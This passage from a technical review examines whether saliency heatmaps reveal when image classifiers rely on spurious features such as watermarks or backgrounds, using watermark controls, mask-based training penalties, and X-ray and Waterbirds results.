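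For visible features, Adebayo and colleagues recommend that users choose a picture containing the suspected feature and compute the map for the class associated with that feature. Someone who follows this advice already has a hypothesis about which feature the model uses, and could also test it by removing the feature.

### A watermark that means nothing

Clark and colleagues ran the most direct test of the horse story by adding the control it lacked. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture, so the watermark predicted the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third, none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

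The networks trained on the tied version clearly used the watermark. The table shows their AUROC, which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture as more likely to show a dog:

| Watermark in training | Tested on tied data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
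| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to every test picture and made maps with five methods, including the two variants of LRP that the horse study had used and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backprop. For each map they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. A ratio of 2 means that a watermark pixel got twice the importance of a typical pixel. If the maps reflected reliance, the ratio would be high for the first group of networks and lower for the others. These are the results, averaged over cats and dogs:

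| Method | Tied to class | Balanced | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP (ε variant) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP (αβ variant) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

With every method, the highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.7. When the watermark was absent from the same pictures, the ratio for that area was close to 1.

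Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these ratios. The version of the training data explained 8% to 31%, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned. But most of that effect came from the networks that had not seen watermarks. Between the tied and balanced networks, training explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was slightly higher for the tied networks with every method, but the difference was too small to use for judging a single map.

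A second experiment used brightness, which, like blur, affects the whole picture. The researchers darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures in a large collection. The AUROC of networks trained on these data fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the class. With four of the five methods, the importance given to the brightness channel depended on the brightness of the test picture, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth method, deconvolution, did what a user would want and gave brightness extra importance in darkened and lightened pictures only for the networks that relied on it.

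The researchers also repeated the watermark experiment with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks classified just as well, but Gradient SHAP and the ε variant of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This would make sense if these methods, like gradient times input, give larger values to pixels with larger numbers.

### How far this result reaches

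A high ratio for the balanced or watermark-free networks may partly reflect a real effect of the watermark on the output. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. The watermark also seems to have disturbed the networks that had never seen one, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data. Clark and colleagues compared the maps with how the networks were trained, rather than with how much each output changed when they added the watermark. The horse story, however, uses the map as evidence that the network had learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse. The ratios do not support that inference, since they were about the same when the watermark carried no information about the class.

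All the ratios use absolute values, which discard the sign, the part of the map that changed fastest in the randomisation tests. In a tied network the watermark should push the score towards "dog", while in a balanced network its pixels might push in both directions and largely cancel. Signed maps might therefore separate the two groups better. The study also did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or occlusion, and it used one type of small network with default settings for the attribution methods. Omitting Grad-CAM matters most here, because papers on invariant learning use it so often.

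The results from Cardozo and colleagues also suggest that a single ratio misses some of the information in a map. Their classifier could use the whole pattern of values, and it identified the kind of network from most maps of pictures that contained the feature. However, the two studies used different pictures and networks, so they are not directly comparable.

The original finding about horses still holds, because cutting and pasting the tag changed the classifier's answers. The map was valuable because it led the researchers to the tag, which nobody had suspected. But a classifier that had learned nothing about tags could have produced a similar map, and the researchers could not have told the difference without the edits.

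### A control for a heatmap

Suppose researchers claim that ordinary training produces a network that uses grass, that invariant training removes this reliance, and that heatmaps show the change. They can check whether their maps are able to show it:

1. Train several networks of the same design on pictures where cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, and several more on pictures where each animal stands on each ground equally often. If pasting is necessary to balance the second set, paste the animals in the first set too, so that both contain the same editing flaws.
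2. Swap the backgrounds, or compute the spurious score, to confirm that the first group depends on the ground and the second does not.
3. Make maps of the same pictures for both groups, with the same method, baseline and colour scale. Record what share of the total importance is on the background, with and without signs.
4. Run an edge detector on the same pictures and record its share too.

If the maps assign 35% to 45% of the importance to the background for the first group of networks and 10% to 15% for the second, they can distinguish the two groups on these pictures. A share of 12% for the invariantly trained network would then be some evidence that it no longer uses the background. If the second group's share is instead 33% to 46%, the maps cannot distinguish the groups, and a low share for the invariantly trained network needs another explanation. The spread within each group also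 provides the baseline that the cause-for-concern values lack.

Researchers who cannot train new networks can still randomise the weights of the one they have and run an edge detector, though these are weaker controls. The edge detector takes almost no effort and is particularly useful for animal photographs. Photographers often focus on the animal and leave the background soft, so most of the sharp edges are on the animal. If an edge detector puts 80% of its total response on the cow, a heatmap that does the same is no evidence that the network has learned to ignore the grass. Researchers who report mask overlap, the measure that Viviano and colleagues use, should therefore report the edge detector's overlap as well.

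## Checking whether better maps go with better generalisation

A heatmap that highlights the object would be more persuasive if networks with such maps also did better in new environments. To test this, researchers need networks whose maps match the object to different degrees. They can produce these networks with training methods that penalise using anything outside a human-drawn mask. The network still sees whole pictures and needs no masks after training.

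### What the penalties measure

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, penalises the input gradient outside the mask. GradMask, from 2019, does the same with a different gradient. For two labels with scores f₀ and f₁ and probabilities p₀ and p₁, Viviano and colleagues give the gradients as:

RRR: ∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂x
GradMask: ∂|f₀ − f₁|/∂x

The RRR gradient is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 this factor is 0.2, and RRR squares it, so the penalty is 4% of what it would be without the factor. If a network gives both classes equal probability, it incurs no RRR penalty, however steeply its scores depend on the background. GradMask does not have this factor, which may partly explain why RRR did poorly in the experiments below and why Chang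 and colleagues, who also found that RRR performed badly, used a version of GradMask instead.

Viviano and colleagues introduced ActDiff, which makes a copy of each training picture with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. It then penalises the distance between the network's activations, the values it computes internally, for the two versions. This resembles a background swap more than a heatmap. Shuffling destroys shapes but largely keeps the mix of colours, so a network that used only the average green of the ground would incur little penalty.

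They also tried two related methods. Masked training uses the shuffled copies in place of the originals. The adversarial method trains a second network to predict from the classifier's activations whether the background is shuffled, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail.

### When the map was a training target

GradMask trains a network to minimise its gradient on the background, so a gradient map will usually show little there afterwards. But the network may still use the background, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. The gradient can be zero on both grass and sand even if moving a cow from one to the other changes the answer. A kind of map that training did not target is therefore better evidence of whether the network uses the background, and swapping the background to see if the answer changes is better still.

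A map can also change while the predictions stay the same. Setpal and Liu prove this for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM in which the values of each label's map add up to that label's score. Adding the same pattern to every label's map raises or lowers all the scores equally, so the probabilities do not change. For example:

| | Animal | Background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow map, original | 1 | 3 | 4 |
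| Camel map, original | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cow map, altered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel map, altered | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The altered cow map is blank on the background, but the background still contributes 3 of the 5 points that separate the labels. If some of the network's features respond only to the background, an engineer can alter the map this way by adding the same amounts to every label's last-layer weights. More generally, many networks give almost the same answers on a set of pictures, and training can select one with attractive maps.

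### Counting crosses

Viviano and colleagues compared these methods on three tasks, training ten networks with each method. In every task, a spurious feature accompanied one label in training and the other in the test. They measured mask overlap on randomly chosen test pictures. They measured generalisation by AUC (another name for AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the network ranks every pair of pictures the wrong way round.

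In the synthetic task, a network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. The crosses could appear anywhere. In training, a small box sat in the bottom left corner of pictures with one cross and in the bottom right corner of pictures with two. The test swapped the corners. Ordinary training produced networks that followed the box and had a test AUC of about 0.

The ActDiff and adversarial networks both learned to count the crosses, though the adversarial ones had more difficulty. GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never did as well, but they stopped the networks from following the box. With all four methods, the maps moved away from the box, and across all the networks higher overlap went with higher AUC.

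Masked training was a partial exception. Its networks generalised well even though their maps still highlighted the box. The box's pixels were always scrambled during training, so the networks could not learn what its position meant.

### Two X-ray tasks

The next task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, while in the test 90% came from NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, because earlier networks had seemed to rely on the patient's shoulder. Overlap with the mask therefore measures whether the highlighted pixels are away from the edges, not whether they are on the heart.

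In the third task, the label was pneumonia and the spurious feature was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. Here the masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The table gives AUC and the overlap of integrated gradients in the test:

| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
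| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The hospital results are mixed. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but masked training had the highest AUC with much less overlap than either. Whether masked training raised or lowered overlap depends on the map used. With plain gradients, overlap fell from 0.40 to 0.38. The differences in AUC are also small compared with the variation between networks trained the same way, which had a standard deviation of 0.05 for ordinary training and 0.09 for masked training.

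The pneumonia results show more clearly that AUC and overlap need not rise together. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. One sentence in the paper describes a slight increase in overlap, but its table shows a decrease with all three kinds of map. GradMask had the best overlap when the maps were plain gradients (0.17, compared with 0.10 for ordinary training), but its AUC was no better than chance. It may have made the networks stop relying on the view without teaching them to recognise pneumonia. When the correlation reverses in the test, ignoring the spurious feature is enough to raise the AUC to 0.5.

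Overlap also needs a baseline. If a mask covers a share q of the picture, highlighting the same number of pixels at random gives an overlap of about q/(2 − q), which is 0.05 for a mask covering a tenth of the picture and 0.33 for one covering half. An overlap of 0.05 with the pneumonia boxes could therefore be no better than chance, depending on the size of the boxes.

Maps can also improve when there is little generalisation to gain. When the researchers drew sick and healthy patients equally from both hospitals, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

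### What raised the AUC

The ActDiff penalty itself probably did not cause the large gain on pneumonia. When Viviano and colleagues repeated their search for the best settings and allowed much smaller penalties, the search selected a penalty weight of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was still 0.71. A term with that weight can hardly have affected training, although they suggest that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the pneumonia masks are small. Another setting seems a more likely cause. One candidate is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In the main experiment, it was about 240 times lower for ActDiff than for ordinary training.

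The researchers also chose the settings and the stopping point using validation images in which the correlation was already reversed. In a further experiment, where the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, ActDiff's test AUC on pneumonia was 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 of ordinary training. A hospital with no data from a different environment therefore could not expect the gain in the table. The finding about maps still holds, because that gain of almost half a point in AUC, whatever its cause, came without any improvement in overlap.

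Viviano and colleagues offer some explanations for the weak relationship. A filter that the network learned inside the mask can also respond to something outside it. Also, none of the methods stops a network from using a spurious feature inside the mask. For example, the view changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a network could detect the view from the pixels inside the mask alone.

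A map can also highlight areas outside the mask for a good reason. A radiologist may judge a cloudy patch by comparing it with clear lung elsewhere, and the map for a network that did the same would highlight the clear lung too.

Viviano and colleagues used small samples, with 2,696 training images in the pneumonia task, and large shifts between training and test data. They therefore call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that good maps and good generalisation are unrelated.

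### Object masks and swapped backgrounds

Chang and colleagues report that their training methods improved both accuracy and attribution maps. The methods add altered pictures to the training data. Some keep the object and its label but have a new background. In others, a fill replaces the object, and the model is trained to give the original label a lower probability. Chang and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and the camera-trap pictures.

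They scored the maps on the test sets instead of showing a few examples. The score treats each pixel's importance as a prediction of whether the pixel belongs to the object, and is 100 if every object pixel gets a higher value than every background pixel. They also ran a background swap on ImageNet-9, giving each object a background from the next class on the list. The last column below shows how many percentage points the swap added to the model's predicted probability of that next class.

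| Training | Map score | Accuracy after swap | Effect of swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2 | 47.5% | 10.1 |
| Shuffled backgrounds added | 61.6 | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| Pictures without the object added | 58.7 | 50.0% | 7.4 |
| Both, with a gradient penalty | 61.2 | 55.5% | 6.8 |
| Strong gradient penalty alone | 61.2 | 45.9% | – |

The combined method improved on ordinary training in every column. The strong gradient penalty produced the same map score, but its accuracy was almost ten points lower. The map score is also a poor guide to how much a network depends on the background. Adding shuffled backgrounds gave the best maps but reduced the effect of the swap by only 0.9 points, whereas adding pictures without the object reduced it by 2.7 points and hardly changed the maps.

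The pattern on Waterbirds is similar. The combined method raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 76.1% to 90.6%, while the map score rose only from 48.8 to 50.2. A strong gradient penalty raised the map score to 57.7 but lowered accuracy to 72.4%. The camera-trap test used new locations instead of swapped backgrounds, and the best method raised the AUC from 70.2% to 74.0%.

Across all the networks they trained, the map score explained 40% of the variation in accuracy on the swapped ImageNet-9 pictures, 8% on mismatched Waterbirds and 16% at new camera traps. If both measures were normally distributed, then in a random pair of networks the one with the better map would also be more accurate about 72%, 59% and 63% of the time. Choosing a network by its map would therefore be better than chance on all three datasets, but not by much on Waterbirds and the camera traps.

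### Penalising the background in the map

Setpal and Liu's training method uses the difference between two labels' HiResCAMs, which removes the shared pattern in the cow and camel example. The loss penalises the absolute values of this difference map on the background. Across the test sets, the background's share of the map's total importance fell from 46% to 13% on Waterbirds and from 32% to 15% on the ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds.

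These figures mostly show that the penalty worked, since training targeted the same kind of map. Tests on altered pictures provide independent evidence. The method improved accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds, as described earlier, and slightly on the ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds, from 74.8% to 75.8%. Setpal and Liu also covered the objects with tiles in Hard-ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with informative backgrounds. Ordinary networks named the covered object in 77% of the pictures, and networks trained with the method did so in 47%. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the networks trained with the method still relied heavily on the surroundings.

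A network can rely on the background even when little of its attribution falls there, because, as with Grad-CAM, the background can affect the output through cells that lie on the animal. On Waterbirds too, the new networks were still much less accurate on mismatched backgrounds than on matching ones, despite their clean maps.

Results for rival methods also show that accuracy can improve without the maps improving, and the reverse. One of these methods, EBL, penalises positive map values on the background. On Waterbirds, the share of importance its maps placed on the background rose from 46% to 56%, yet accuracy on mismatched backgrounds also rose, from 42% to 51%. On the hardest test in *Spawrious*, EBL cut the share from 45% to 21%, but accuracy stayed at about 81%.

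### Maps that a paper only displays

Yuan and colleagues provide weaker evidence, because they show Grad-CAM maps for only a few test pictures, which they call representative, and do not score the maps against masks. However, their training uses no masks and does not target the maps, so a penalty on the maps cannot explain how they look.

The accuracy results come from standard image-retrieval datasets with their original backgrounds. The share of searches whose top result was the right species rose from 71.1% to 73.2% for birds, and the equivalent share for cars rose from 90.1% to 92.7%. The test species do not appear in training, but their usual habitats remain in the pictures, so a network could still benefit from using habitat. The part of the method that targets backgrounds added 1.2 points for birds and 1.4 for cars, although according to the paper, backgrounds should matter most for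 birds.

The way the method identifies background features is also a concern. It looks for features that vary a lot within each class and little between classes, which fits a background unrelated to the label better than one spuriously correlated with it. Suppose a feature is 1 for water and −1 for land, half the bird species live near water, and 95% of each species' pictures show its usual habitat. The feature's variance is 0.19 within a species and 0.81 between species, so the paper's formula gives it a weight of 0.32 as a background feature. A clear background feature would get almost 1, and a perfect object feature 0.27. The method would therefore treat this spurious feature almost as if it were part of the bird. Swapping the backgrounds would show whether this happens in practice.

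### Why the findings differ

Maps and accuracy can improve together when the spurious feature is in a different place from the object, as with the box in the synthetic task or the scenery in Waterbirds. If the network then relies on the object instead, the map improves, and so does accuracy if the test breaks the correlation. But if the spurious feature affects the whole picture, as a hospital's equipment does, a network could stop using its traces at the edges and keep using them in the lungs, which would increase the overlap without improving the AUC.

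The training method can also be a confounder, a common cause of better maps and higher accuracy. Chang and colleagues suggest that shuffled backgrounds help partly by providing more pictures of each object, which helps the network learn to recognise objects. That could improve both even if the network depended on the background almost as much as before, as the small change in the effect of the swap suggests.
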